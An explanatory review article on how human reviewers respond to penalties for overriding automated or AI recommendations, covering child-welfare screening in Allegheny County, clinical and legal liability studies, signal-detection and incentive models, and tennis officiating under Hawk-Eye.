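# How workers respond when they are penalised for disagreeing with an AI system

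## Human review, overrides and the penalties attached to them

Many organisations that automate decisions keep a person in the process. In some, an algorithm makes a recommendation and an employee accepts or rejects it; in others, the employee decides and software checks the decision afterwards. Employees are often penalised in some way for disagreeing with the system, whether by having to fill in an extra form or by facing a disciplinary case. Economists, psychologists, sociologists and lawyers have studied how employees respond. The practical worry is that reviewers who are penalised for disagreeing will stop catching the system's errors, which is usually the reason for having them.

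When someone phones Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report suspected child neglect, a call screener gathers the details and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model in use since 2016. The tool produces a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a judge will remove the child from home within two years. A supervisor then decides whether to send an investigator.

Suppose a caller reports that a fifteen-year-old is skipping school, and the model gives the case a score near the top of its scale. A supervisor described cases like this to Kawakami et al. (2022), who spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. The supervisor thought the family's past dealings with public programmes had raised the score, but said that "truancy doesn't put a 15 or 16-year-old kid at high risk". The supervisor knows what the caller said and why, while the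 model has only administrative records and a broad category for the type of allegation. Private information, meaning facts about a case that the person has and the system lacks, is the best argument for letting a person make the final decision.

At the time of the study, a score of 18 or more triggered what the county called a mandatory screen-in. A supervisor who wanted to screen the report out had to go through an override process and write down the reasons. An analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Nobody had told the staff how many were too many, but several believed they had made too many in some months. Some said they had sent cases for investigation against their own judgement. "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool," one explained.

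Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes the same arrangement differently. The county responds to a question about whether caseworkers will be afraid to "defy the score" by saying that supervisors have full discretion and sent investigators in only 63 percent of "mandatory" cases in the tool's first full year. It also says that it documents and reviews overrides. Both accounts can be true. Supervisors often contradicted the tool, but the 63 percent figure does not show how often they followed it reluctantly.

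### Who checks whom

In human-in-the-loop review, a person must approve, change or reject an automated output before it takes effect. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation is called an override. In algorithmic review, a person decides first and an automated system then checks or overturns the decision, as when ball tracking corrects a tennis umpire's call.

A worker can review an AI system's output and have their own decision checked by software in the same case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats the parties to oversight as roles that one person may combine, and gives an example from radiology. A tool marks suspect regions on a head scan, and the radiologist accepts or overrides its reading. Other software then flags possible misdiagnoses for a senior colleague to audit. Something similar happens in Allegheny County with a single system,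 where the score a supervisor receives as advice is later used at the monthly meeting to assess decisions. A supervisor who expects this has a reason to consider how the decision will be judged while still weighing the advice.

### What disagreement can cost

The most visible penalty is formal discipline, such as a warning, suspension or dismissal. Workers can also be penalised less visibly, through lost pay or assignments. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. Under such targets, a reviewer who stops to dispute an output falls behind. Staff at some health insurers have described targets for keeping close to an algorithm's forecast.

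Overriding a system can also bring extra work, embarrassment or legal risk. Allegheny supervisors must justify overrides in writing. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento, needed a physician's approval to dismiss a sepsis alert for her leukaemia patient that she was sure was mistaken, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. An umpire overruled by replay is embarrassed in front of a crowd. A professional who departs from a system's advice may bear more of the legal blame if things go badly.

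A penalty for disagreement is any such burden that falls on a worker for departing from the system, whether or not the worker was right. A penalty for being wrong is different and can have the opposite effect. In Canadian HR Reporter's *'It was the AI, not me'* (2026), the Canadian employment lawyer Vanessa Lapointe says an employer may fairly discipline an employee who pastes an AI tool's invented facts into work for a client without checking them. The threat of discipline gives people a reason to check. The override form in Allegheny County instead discourages supervisors from changing the score, because it takes as long to fill in when they are right.

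Workers may feel blamed for AI errors and also unsafe overriding the AI. In an IBM survey cited in the same article, 43 percent of employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, while 41 percent of personnel chiefs believed that many employees may not feel safe overriding it. These figures reflect opinions and do not count disciplinary cases.

Legal blame mixes the two kinds of penalty, since people sue only after harm. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two hypothetical malpractice suits, according to the university's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient. That share fell to half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly three-quarters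 when the AI had found it. The radiologist's mistake was the same each time, so the extra blame came from missing a bleed that the AI had found.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy and rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision from 1 to 7. An AI system had advised either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. American laypeople rated doctors who gave the unusual dose 5.16 on average if the AI had advised that dose and 4.74 if it had advised the standard one, although the patient, treatment and harm were the same. German physicians drew a similar distinction, but German laypeople did not. When the AI had advised the unusual dose, all three groups gave equivalent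 ratings to accepting and rejecting its advice, presumably because following the AI then meant departing from standard care.

Gaps of this size in ratings of an invented case are weak evidence of how a court would rule. Radiologists' expectations of the courts may matter more day to day, and those expectations can change. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of chest X-ray software in the National Health Service, some British radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with the software for fear of liability, but soon became comfortable overriding it.

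### Five ways to respond

Managers usually hope workers will respond by taking more care, such as by rereading the file, ringing the caller back or asking a colleague. The designers of the Allegheny tool meant the written rationale to have this effect by adding friction and prompting reflection. But the supervisors who had to write it told Kawakami et al. that it was tedious and that they saw no value in it.

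A worker may instead move their decision threshold, which is how sure they must be before choosing one answer over the other. For example, a supervisor who is afraid of missing an abused child can start to investigate on weaker evidence without judging the files any more accurately.

Strategic compliance is following the system against one's own judgement because disagreeing would have worse consequences for oneself. The Allegheny staff who sent out investigators they thought unnecessary were doing this, and the burden fell on the families and on the caseworkers who had to investigate. In symbolic compliance, by contrast, officials consult a score for show and then decide as they always have. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several reactions to risk scores described in earlier research.

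Workers game a measure when they improve the measured result without improving the decision, for example by altering the inputs or copying the expected answer. One participant in the Allegheny study believed that allegation categories fed into the score, and did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" if that would raise it unfairly. This is a borderline case of gaming, because a lower score avoids an override, but the worker's stated motive was fairness and the resulting decision may have been better. Incentives meant to encourage independent thought can also invite gaming. In the experiment reported in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), 180 people classified images with AI advice, and fixed incentives led to strategic behaviour that defeated the incentives' purpose.

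Refusal means openly or quietly declining to use the system, give it data or follow its instructions. Scientific American describes an emergency nurse named Hart whose hospital's AI raised a sepsis alert for a patient. Protocol called for a rapid infusion of fluids, but Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway, and he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered a different treatment.

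### Why agreement is hard to read

Strategic compliance looks the same from outside as automation bias, which is sincere over-trust in an automated output, but the worker believes something different. Given a score of 19, a supervisor with automation bias concludes that the child is in danger and sends an investigator, while a strategically compliant supervisor sends one despite thinking the child is safe. Only the strategically compliant supervisor would give a different answer if asked in confidence, with nothing at stake.

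Workplace pressure can lead supervisors to trust an AI system too much or to keep quiet about errors they notice, so its presence does not show which problem is occurring. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, identifies individual, motivational, organisational and contextual factors that contribute to automation bias alongside the system's design. Training people to spot the system's errors may help supervisors who trust it too much, but it does nothing for those who already spot the errors and keep quiet.

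Managers mostly see the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's decision matches the system's output. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports a "concurrence rate" of 61 percent for automatic screen-ins between December 2016 and November 2018. A high rate could mean that the system is good and its reviewers independently reach the same answers. It could equally come from over-trust, fear, or staff who adjust the inputs until the output suits them. Even where people and scores match, the score may have had little influence. Eiermann and colleagues read transcripts of Colorado caseworkers discussing 207 referrals, some with a risk score in front of them, and found only two instances in which a high score changed the decision.

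### Threshold and sensitivity

A worker's accuracy depends on their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell the two kinds of case apart, and their threshold, which is how much evidence they require before acting. A single accuracy percentage combines the two, but signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, measures them separately.

A hypothetical screener reads 200 reports, 100 of which involve a child in danger. She flags 84 of the dangerous cases and 16 of the harmless ones. Then the newspapers report a death that her office failed to prevent, and she begins to flag anything doubtful, including 93 dangerous cases and 31 harmless ones. A year later her manager complains about needless investigations, and she becomes strict, flagging 69 dangerous cases and 7 harmless ones. She makes 168 correct decisions at first and 162 in each of the later periods, but she misses 7 children in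 danger in the nervous year and 31 in the strict year.

The standard formulas show that her skill never changed. Let H be the share of dangerous cases she flags and F the share of harmless cases she flags. Z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent about −1. Her sensitivity, d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), is about 2 in all three periods. Her threshold, c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], moves from 0 to −0.5 and then to +0.5.

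The same measures apply to a person who checks a machine. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the machine's errors as the thing to detect. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer detects errors, and response bias, their term for the threshold, is how readily the reviewer reports one given the same evidence. A penalty for overriding would be expected to raise the threshold first, so that the reviewer still notices apparent mistakes but wants to be surer before reporting them.

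People's threshold for how much evidence they need before making a decision can also shift without any threat of a penalty. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than people working alone. Those who got tools for exploring the evidence instead of a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as the unaided group. Prior knowledge of the task made people better at telling whether a theme was present but did not steady their threshold. The participants were laypeople solving word puzzles, so it is unclear how far the result applies to hospitals. The result does mean that a shift in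 staff decisions after an AI system is introduced is, by itself, weak evidence that penalties caused the shift.

### A hundred cases

Ranking reviewers by how often they agree with an AI can put a less accurate reviewer first, even when the right answers are known. For example, an AI might be right in 90 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. Reviewer A overrides it 8 times, correcting 6 errors and spoiling 2 correct outputs, and so finishes with 90 + 6 − 2 = 94 correct decisions and an agreement rate of 92 percent. Reviewer B never overrides it and finishes with 90 correct decisions and an agreement rate of 100 percent.

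Two more reviewers show how little the metric measures. C overrides the AI as often as A but is right only twice. D overturns every error and nothing else.

| Reviewer | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Correct decisions | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 94 | 92% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 90 | 100% |
| C | 2 | 6 | 86 | 92% |
| D | 10 | 0 | 100 | 90% |

Every override, good or bad, lowers the agreement rate by a point. A and C therefore have the same rate, although A made eight more correct decisions, and D, who made no mistakes, has the lowest.

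B's record is the hardest to interpret. B never overrode the AI, rightly or wrongly, so B's sensitivity cannot be calculated. B may have noticed none of the ten errors, or may have noticed all ten and decided that mentioning them was not worth the trouble.

Organisations still have an understandable reason to use the agreement rate, because it is available the same day, while whether the AI was right often can't be known that soon. The Allegheny score, for example, predicts what will happen to a child over two years. But if a manager set a target of 95 percent agreement, each reviewer could override at most five cases in a hundred, and D could meet the target only by letting at least five known errors through.

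## Why a penalty for disagreement changes what a reviewer does

A reviewer decides whether to spend effort checking each output of an AI system and, if it looks wrong, whether to override it. Reviewer B, who accepted all hundred outputs, may not have checked them, or may have noticed errors and let them stand. Economists model these choices by comparing what the reviewer stands to gain and lose from each option. A penalty for disagreement changes that comparison, so it can change what she does even when her skill and information stay the same.

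### The cost of effort

Even without a penalty for disagreement, a reviewer has a reason to defer too often, because accepting an AI's answer takes less work than checking it. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Joshua Holstein and his colleagues describe a worker who sees an AI's answer and either accepts it or solves the case herself. She earns a reward, γ, if the final answer is correct and incurs a penalty, β, if it is wrong. Solving the case also takes effort, λ, whether or not she gets it right.

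Let P_AI be the probability that the AI is right and P_H the probability that she would be right on her own. On average, accepting is worth P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β to her, and solving the case is worth P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ. She accepts whenever accepting is worth at least as much, which simplifies to:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a worker gains 6 points for a right answer, loses 4 for a wrong one, and counts the effort as a loss of 0.5. The last term is then 0.05, so a worker who would be right 90 percent of the time accepts the answer of any AI that is right at least 85 percent of the time. She does this even when she knows she is the better judge, because the extra accuracy is worth no more to her than the effort she saves. The gap between her own accuracy and the accuracy she accepts from the AI narrows as the stakes rise or the work gets easier, and it disappears only when the work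 takes no effort.

An employer could also close it by paying a bonus each time she solves a case herself and gets it right. The bonus that exactly offsets the effort is λ/P_H, or about 0.56 points here. The bonus has to be larger for harder cases, where she is less likely to earn it.

The model assumes that the worker is rational and knows how accurate she is, and that the AI's stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 85 percent confidence are right 85 percent of the time. Real workers fall short of this, but even if a manager trained away every misjudgement, they would still defer to the AI too much.

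The model also depends on someone finding out whether the final answer was right. An Allegheny supervisor may never find out, so for her γ and β mostly represent conscience, professional pride and the fear of a tragedy that makes the news.

### Charging for an override

The model contains no penalty for disagreement, but it is easy to add one. The extension below is an illustration with invented numbers. A reviewer has already examined a case with two possible answers, and she believes with probability p that the AI is wrong. S stands for γ + β, the difference to her between ending up right and ending up wrong. Any override costs her d, whether it is right or wrong. (This d is unrelated to the sensitivity measure d′.)

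Following the AI is worth (1 − p)γ − pβ to her, and overriding it is worth pγ − (1 − p)β − d. Subtracting one from the other leaves (2p − 1)S − d, so she overrides only if:

p > 1/2 + d/(2S)

With no penalty, a reviewer overrides the AI whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. Suppose a correct decision is worth S more to her than a wrong one, and she loses d each time she overrides. If S is 10 and d is 4, she has to be more than 70 percent sure that the AI is wrong before she overrides it. If she is only 65 percent sure, she follows it, and over a hundred such cases she gets about 35 right when she would have got about 65 right by overriding. This is strategic compliance. In signal detection theory, the penalty has raised her threshold for overriding without changing her sensitivity, which is her ability to tell when the AI is wrong.

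The stakes matter as much as the size of the penalty. If the stakes S are only 3, perhaps because nobody will learn who was right, a penalty of 4 stops her from overriding even when she is certain. She never overrides when the penalty d is at least S. A form that takes twenty minutes to fill in can therefore stop her from overriding in a case she does not expect to hear about again.

Employers and courts can instead impose the penalty d only when an override turns out to be wrong. Or they can drop the penalty for overriding and treat errors made by following the AI more leniently, so that a reviewer loses β − e instead of β for such an error. The same subtraction gives a threshold for each rule.

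| Rule | She overrides if p exceeds | With S = 10 and d or e = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Cost d on every override | 1/2 + d/(2S) | 0.70 |
| Cost d on wrong overrides only | (S + d)/(2S + d) | 0.58 |
| Leniency e for errors made by following the AI | S/(2S − e) | 0.625 |

A reviewer who is 60 percent sure that the AI is wrong overrides it when the penalty applies only to wrong overrides, but not under the other two penalty rules. A penalty on wrong overrides also never deters a reviewer who is certain the AI is wrong, because she does not expect to incur it.

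Leniency towards people who follow an AI can also discourage disagreement, though this effect is easy to overlook. American laypeople who judged a chemotherapy case were more forgiving of an unusual dose when an AI had recommended it. A doctor who expects such leniency has a reason to go along with the AI, even though no one has threatened her for disagreeing.

### Why checking can stop

All of these thresholds apply to a reviewer who has already looked at the case. Whether she looks depends on how much she gains by correcting an error. Suppose the AI errs in 10 percent of cases, and an inspection finds every error but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.5. If she does not inspect, she accepts the output, since a 10 percent chance of error is far below any of the thresholds. If she inspects, she finds and corrects an error one time in ten, gaining S − d each time, so an inspection is worth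 0.1(S − d) on average before subtracting the effort.

With S at 10 and no penalty, the value of inspecting is 1, which is more than the effort costs. An override penalty of 6 lowers it to 0.4, and she stops inspecting. She would stop at any penalty above 5. A penalty only for wrong overrides would leave the value at 1, because a reviewer who has inspected the case properly never makes one. Leniency of 4 would reduce the value to 0.6.

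A reviewer who has stopped looking for errors is harder to detect than one who notices them but agrees with the AI to avoid the penalty, because she has no hidden opinion to reveal in confidence. She can honestly say that she saw nothing wrong, just like someone who trusts the AI too much. Training her to spot errors would do little good, because it would not give her any more reason to look for them.

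An employer can restore the incentive to check by auditing agreements as well as overrides. Suppose it re-examines a random 20 percent of the outputs the reviewer accepts and charges her 10 for each error it finds. Accepting without looking now costs her an extra 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.2 on average. With the override penalty still at 6, inspecting is worth 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 to her, and she goes back to checking.

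This remedy weakens as the AI improves. If the AI errs in only 1 percent of cases, inspection is worth 0.06 under the same penalty and audits. To get her to check again, the employer would have to raise the charge for a missed error from 10 to more than 230. Dropping the override penalty instead would not be enough, because inspection would still be worth only 0.12.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises as AI becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A rational manager may respond by delaying a better system, choosing a less reliable one that keeps staff engaged, or doing without human review. Keeping people checking costs less if they can tell in advance which outputs are likely to be wrong, because they can concentrate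 on those and leave the rest.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem extends beyond one pay scheme. They consider a worker who can submit an AI's answer unchanged or spend effort on catching its errors. If she is indifferent to risk and her pay is a simple multiple of her correct answers, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. The same is true with random spot checks or payments for agreeing with other workers. More complex formulas can slow the growth but cannot stop it, as long as pay depends only on accuracy.

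Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant errors in a small share of cases where they know the correct answer, and pay a bonus to workers who fix them. If 5 percent of cases contain a planted error and each catch earns 12 points, inspecting a case is worth at least 0.6 points on average, however good the AI is. An override penalty would reduce this incentive, so an employer who also deducted 6 points per override would need to pay a bonus of 18 to keep it the same. The scheme works only if workers cannot tell planted errors from natural ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI made in the past.

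### When the reviewer misjudges the AI or herself

The arithmetic so far assumes that the reviewer knows how often the AI fails. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, drop that assumption. In their model, a worker with limited time chooses between putting more effort into each project and finishing more projects. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always raises total output. If she overestimates it, she cuts her effort so much that results can worsen over some range as the AI improves. If she underestimates it, output still rises, but more slowly, because she spends too long on each project.

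In the inspection example, a reviewer who believes that the AI errs in 4 percent of cases, when the true rate is 10 percent, values an inspection at 0.4 and stops checking even without a penalty. She may not discover her mistake. Qi and Wang cite a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine can fail to learn whether it is better than they are, because they do not check it in enough situations. Someone who stops checking because of a penalty for overriding also stops learning how often the AI is wrong, so she may keep accepting everything after the penalty is removed.

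People also differ in how well they check. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and verify the result, or give it to an AI without verifying. In their model, a worker who benefits at all from delegating a task benefits most from delegating it completely. A tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can therefore move a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything.

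In their illustrative example, passing on the AI's work unchecked can benefit the worker and hurt the employer. The worker gets 75 percent of tasks right and the AI 65 percent. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so she loses 1.4 on average by passing on the AI's work. If doing a task by hand takes effort worth 2.5 to her, she still comes out ahead. The employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears only three-tenths of the burden of her effort, so it loses 2.6 and saves 0.75. Workers who are good at spotting errors verify the AI's work and may become more valuable than they were before the AI arrived. Those who are bad at it become less valuable, although they act rationally and judge the AI correctly. The employer assesses only outcomes and cannot see which workers verified.

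### Recommendations as reference points

Reviewers may still be reluctant to disagree after the formal penalty is removed. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, suggest that people come to treat a recommendation as the default and feel worse about an error if they made it by going against the recommendation.

The main example is a judge deciding whether to release or jail a defendant. Jailing someone who would have caused no trouble costs c_I, and releasing someone who goes on to offend or fails to appear costs c_II. Without an algorithm, the judge releases the defendant if the chance of trouble is at most c_I/(c_I + c_II). If an algorithm has recommended jail, the judge expects an extra cost, Δ, for a release that goes wrong, and the cutoff falls to c_I/(c_I + c_II + Δ). With both costs at 10 and Δ at 4, the judge releases only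 defendants whose risk is below about 42 percent. She must therefore be about 58 percent sure that the algorithm is wrong before she overrides it, which is the threshold when only wrong overrides are penalised.

Part of Δ comes from institutions, since a harmful decision that went against a recommendation is more likely to lead to an audit or a lawsuit. The rest may come from loss aversion, the well-documented tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A judge who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains behaves as if Δ equalled c_II, and with both costs at 10 she releases only defendants whose risk is below a third. Her cutoff would stay the same even if her court abolished every sanction for overriding.

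McLaughlin and Spiess also work through a simple case in which the judge and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will offend if the two add up to at least 1. If both kinds of error count equally, the judge or the algorithm deciding alone gets a quarter of cases wrong. A judge who combines the algorithm's recommendation with her own number, and does not mind departing from it, gets only an eighth wrong. If she is so afraid of contradicting the algorithm that she always follows it, she ignores her own number and the error rate returns to a quarter.

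The penalty for disagreeing is rarely the same in both directions. Releasing a defendant against advice can lead to a widely reported crime, while a judge who jails someone against advice will probably never learn that he would have behaved. Fear of disagreement should therefore push judges towards jail more than towards release, and push doctors towards ordering tests. McLaughlin and Spiess propose recommending the cautious option less often and giving no recommendation when the algorithm is unsure. They prove that, with a suitable "don't know" option that carries no penalty, judge and algorithm together do at least as well as either alone.

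Their main result assumes that the judge wants the same outcomes as the algorithm's designers and differs from them only in her fear of contradicting it. It also assumes that she interprets the recommendation correctly.

### Reputation

A reviewer may also worry about what her overrides reveal about her ability, which can push her towards disagreeing. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a worker who makes forecasts with the help of an algorithm and wants her manager to think she is skilled. Only she knows how skilled she is. The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and, later, the outcome.

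Suppose a low-skilled worker is right 60 percent of the time, the algorithm 70 percent and a high-skilled worker 80 percent. With no algorithm, a manager who starts with even odds that the worker is highly skilled raises the estimate to 57 percent after a correct forecast and lowers it to 33 percent after a wrong one. The worker therefore does best by reporting what she believes.

Once the algorithm is available, the firm would like low-skilled workers to copy it and high-skilled workers to use their own judgement. But if everyone did this, only high-skilled workers would override the algorithm, so anyone who overrode it would be known to be highly skilled, even if her forecast was wrong. Low-skilled workers would then start overriding it too. Weitzner shows that this efficient arrangement cannot last and that low-skilled workers override the algorithm some of the time. The workers' forecasts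 can end up less accurate than the algorithm's.

*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar motive in a model of people who disagree with an AI. In the model, the AI may have noticed something the person missed, such as a clause in a contract, or both may have seen the same facts and weighed them differently. It is easier to admit an oversight than worse judgement, so less skilled people resist correct advice in order to look like experts.

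Li and colleagues conclude that hiding the AI's reasoning can help. A lawyer who sees only the recommendation has to consider that she may have missed a clause, which makes her more willing to change her mind. When skilled lawyers follow the AI more often, following it is no longer a sign that someone is unskilled. The result depends on people updating their beliefs rationally, and it doesn't account for other uses of an explanation, such as letting a reviewer see that the AI has used the wrong file.

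*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) proposes that people depart from the most accurate choice because they care how others see them, even when neither pay nor reputation is at stake.

Reputation can also make people conform. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to agree with their supervisor when the firm evaluates them using the supervisor's subjective assessment. A firm may even give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. The same reasoning applies to a manager who treats the AI's output as the right answer and judges staff by how close they come to it.

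Whether reviewers are pushed to agree or disagree with the software therefore depends on how their manager interprets agreement. Radiologists have a reason to disagree if their department suspects them of letting the software do the reading, while the Allegheny staff had a reason to agree if they feared being accused of not using the tool. In both cases, the pressure has little to do with whether the output is correct.

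### Tasks that the employer cannot measure

A reviewer may simply spend her time on the work that is rewarded, without being afraid or anxious to impress. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study employees who have several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such plans expect teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

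They prove an extreme version of the point with a home contractor. He divides his attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and care and courtesy, which she cannot. He is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and he does not mind how he divides it. If she pays any bonus for finishing on time, he moves all his attention there, and the job is worthless to her without some care. A fixed wage is better because he will then divide his work as she asks. The result holds even if he is indifferent to financial risk.

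An employer can easily measure how often a reviewer agrees with the AI and how fast she works, but not how well she catches errors. If her rating depends on her agreement rate and the number of cases she closes, the model implies that she will shift attention away from looking for errors. A larger reward for agreement or a heavier penalty for disagreement would make this worse.

The argument assumes that the duties compete for her time. If doing one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured duty can improve both. This is the best argument for requiring written reasons, because someone who has to explain an override might think harder about the case while writing. The designers of the Allegheny tool hoped for this, although supervisors there did not find the task useful. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do some unmeasured work without extra pay. Reviewers who did not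 care about the quality of the decision would check nothing even on a fixed wage.

### When a penalty improves decisions

So far the reviewer has usually had good reasons for overriding. But if she is overconfident, biased or pursuing her own aims, a penalty can improve her decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a person whose priorities differ from the designer's may decide better when penalised for disagreeing. In Weitzner's model, a moderate penalty might also discourage low-skilled workers from overriding to look skilled, although he does not analyse one.

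Suppose a reviewer overstates her certainty by 20 percentage points, so that when she is 65 percent sure the AI is wrong, it is wrong 45 percent of the time. In a hundred such cases, she would get 45 right by overriding the AI and 55 right by following it. With S at 10, a penalty of 4 on every override means she overrides only when she is more than 70 percent sure. When she is 70 percent sure, the AI is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the penalty exactly corrects her overconfidence. But a colleague who is 65 percent sure, and whose certainty is accurate, would also follow the AI under this rule and get 30 more cases wrong in every hundred than without the penalty.

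The charge of 4 also makes checking less worthwhile. At an AI error rate of 10 percent, an inspection is still worth 0.6, just above its cost of 0.5. At 8 percent, it would be worth 0.8 without the charge but only 0.48 with it, so the reviewer would stop inspecting. An employer who can identify wrong overrides could instead charge about 13 for those alone. This would also set the threshold at 70 percent, but it would not discourage an inspection that reveals the truth.

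An employer can also limit overrides without penalising each one. Frankel (2021), in *Selecting Applicants*, studies a firm that hires on the basis of a test and a manager's impression from interviews. The manager may know things that the test cannot capture, or may just favour certain people. In some conditions the best contract lets the manager hire anyone, as long as the group's average test score is high enough. A manager with a required average of 70 could hire people who scored 50, 70, 70, 75 and 85. She doesn't have to justify hiring the candidate with 50, but she has to balance that score by hiring others who scored above 70, so she has a reason to save exceptions for the people she feels most strongly about. Frankel assumes that the firm knows something about how informed and how biased its managers tend to be.

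Sometimes a reviewer adds too little to justify giving her the final decision. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) models an organisation that designs an algorithm and chooses whether to leave the final decision to a person with private information and possibly different aims. In this model, always keeping a human in the loop makes decisions worse for some of the people they affect, even compared with using no human or no algorithm. Giving the person the most informative algorithm can also be a mistake, because she may use the extra information for her own ends.

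These models differ on penalties largely because they make different assumptions about how reviewers behave. The case for a penalty is strong if most overrides replace a good recommendation with a worse decision. Weitzner's reading of research on bail judges suggests that this happens in some courts. The case is weak if reviewers override mainly when they have information that the system lacks.

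## Tennis and baseball umpires checked by ball tracking

Penalties may make people check more carefully, change how sure they want to be, or both. Testing this in an ordinary workplace is hard because researchers rarely know which decisions were right. For example, nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court if released. In professional tennis and baseball, cameras record where the ball went on every call, including calls that nobody disputes, so researchers can count all of an umpire's mistakes. Umpires also know almost nothing about where the ball went that accurate cameras would miss, even when they have an excellent view.

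In both sports, the system reviews a call after the umpire makes it, so the umpire cannot copy its answer. From 2006, tennis officials' calls could be publicly overturned, but at first nobody graded the officials on the camera data. Major League Baseball graded umpires on tracking data for about two decades before it let players challenge calls in 2026.

### Line calls under Hawk-Eye

In March 2006 a tournament at Key Biscayne, Florida, became the first on the ATP Tour, the top men's circuit, to let players challenge line calls. Challenges are checked with Hawk-Eye, which uses six to ten cameras around the court to reconstruct the ball's path. Its makers put the average error at 3.6 mm, about a twentieth of the ball's width. A player gets two or three challenges in each set and keeps any that succeed. A large screen shows the landing point to the players, officials and crowd, and the call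 changes if Hawk-Eye's result differs.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares 109 men's singles matches played without challenges with 589 played with them, all between 2005 and 2008. Hawk-Eye was already tracking the ball in the matches without challenges, so the researchers could judge both groups by the same standard. They had no record of the officials' calls, so they inferred them from the course of play. For example, if a player hit a ball out and still won the point, the officials must have called it in. The researchers then used the ATP's list of challenges to restore the calls that Hawk-Eye had overturned. They checked this matching against video of 43 matches and found that 4.9 percent of the challenges were matched to the wrong point.

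Officials became more likely to call close balls in when challenges were allowed. Without challenges, they wrongly called "in" on about 25 percent of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With challenges, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjustment for the ball's speed, the score and the type of match. Wrong "out" calls on balls up to 20 mm inside the line fell by 4.1 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from an 11-point fall to a 4-point rise. The fall was clearer for balls 20 to 40 mm inside the line, at 7.7 points. A change in the officials' decision threshold would produce this pattern of more mistakes on one side of the line and fewer on the other.

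The tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and nearly all the matches without challenges came before the matches with them. The data also do not identify the officials, so the researchers could not follow one person through the change. To partly address these problems, they repeated the analysis using only tournaments that appear both with and without challenges. The change in errors just outside the line minus the change just inside it was 14.5 points in the full sample and 10.2 points among the repeated tournaments. The smaller estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.152), but it stayed between 7.7 and 12.5 points whichever tournament they left out, so the direction of the shift is better established than its size.

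### Why officials called more balls in

Reversing a wrong "out" call causes the officials more trouble than reversing a wrong "in" call. If they let play continue after a ball that was out, a successful challenge normally gives the challenger the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so the chair umpire, who runs the match, must judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and either award the point or order a replay. The players may dispute that ruling too.

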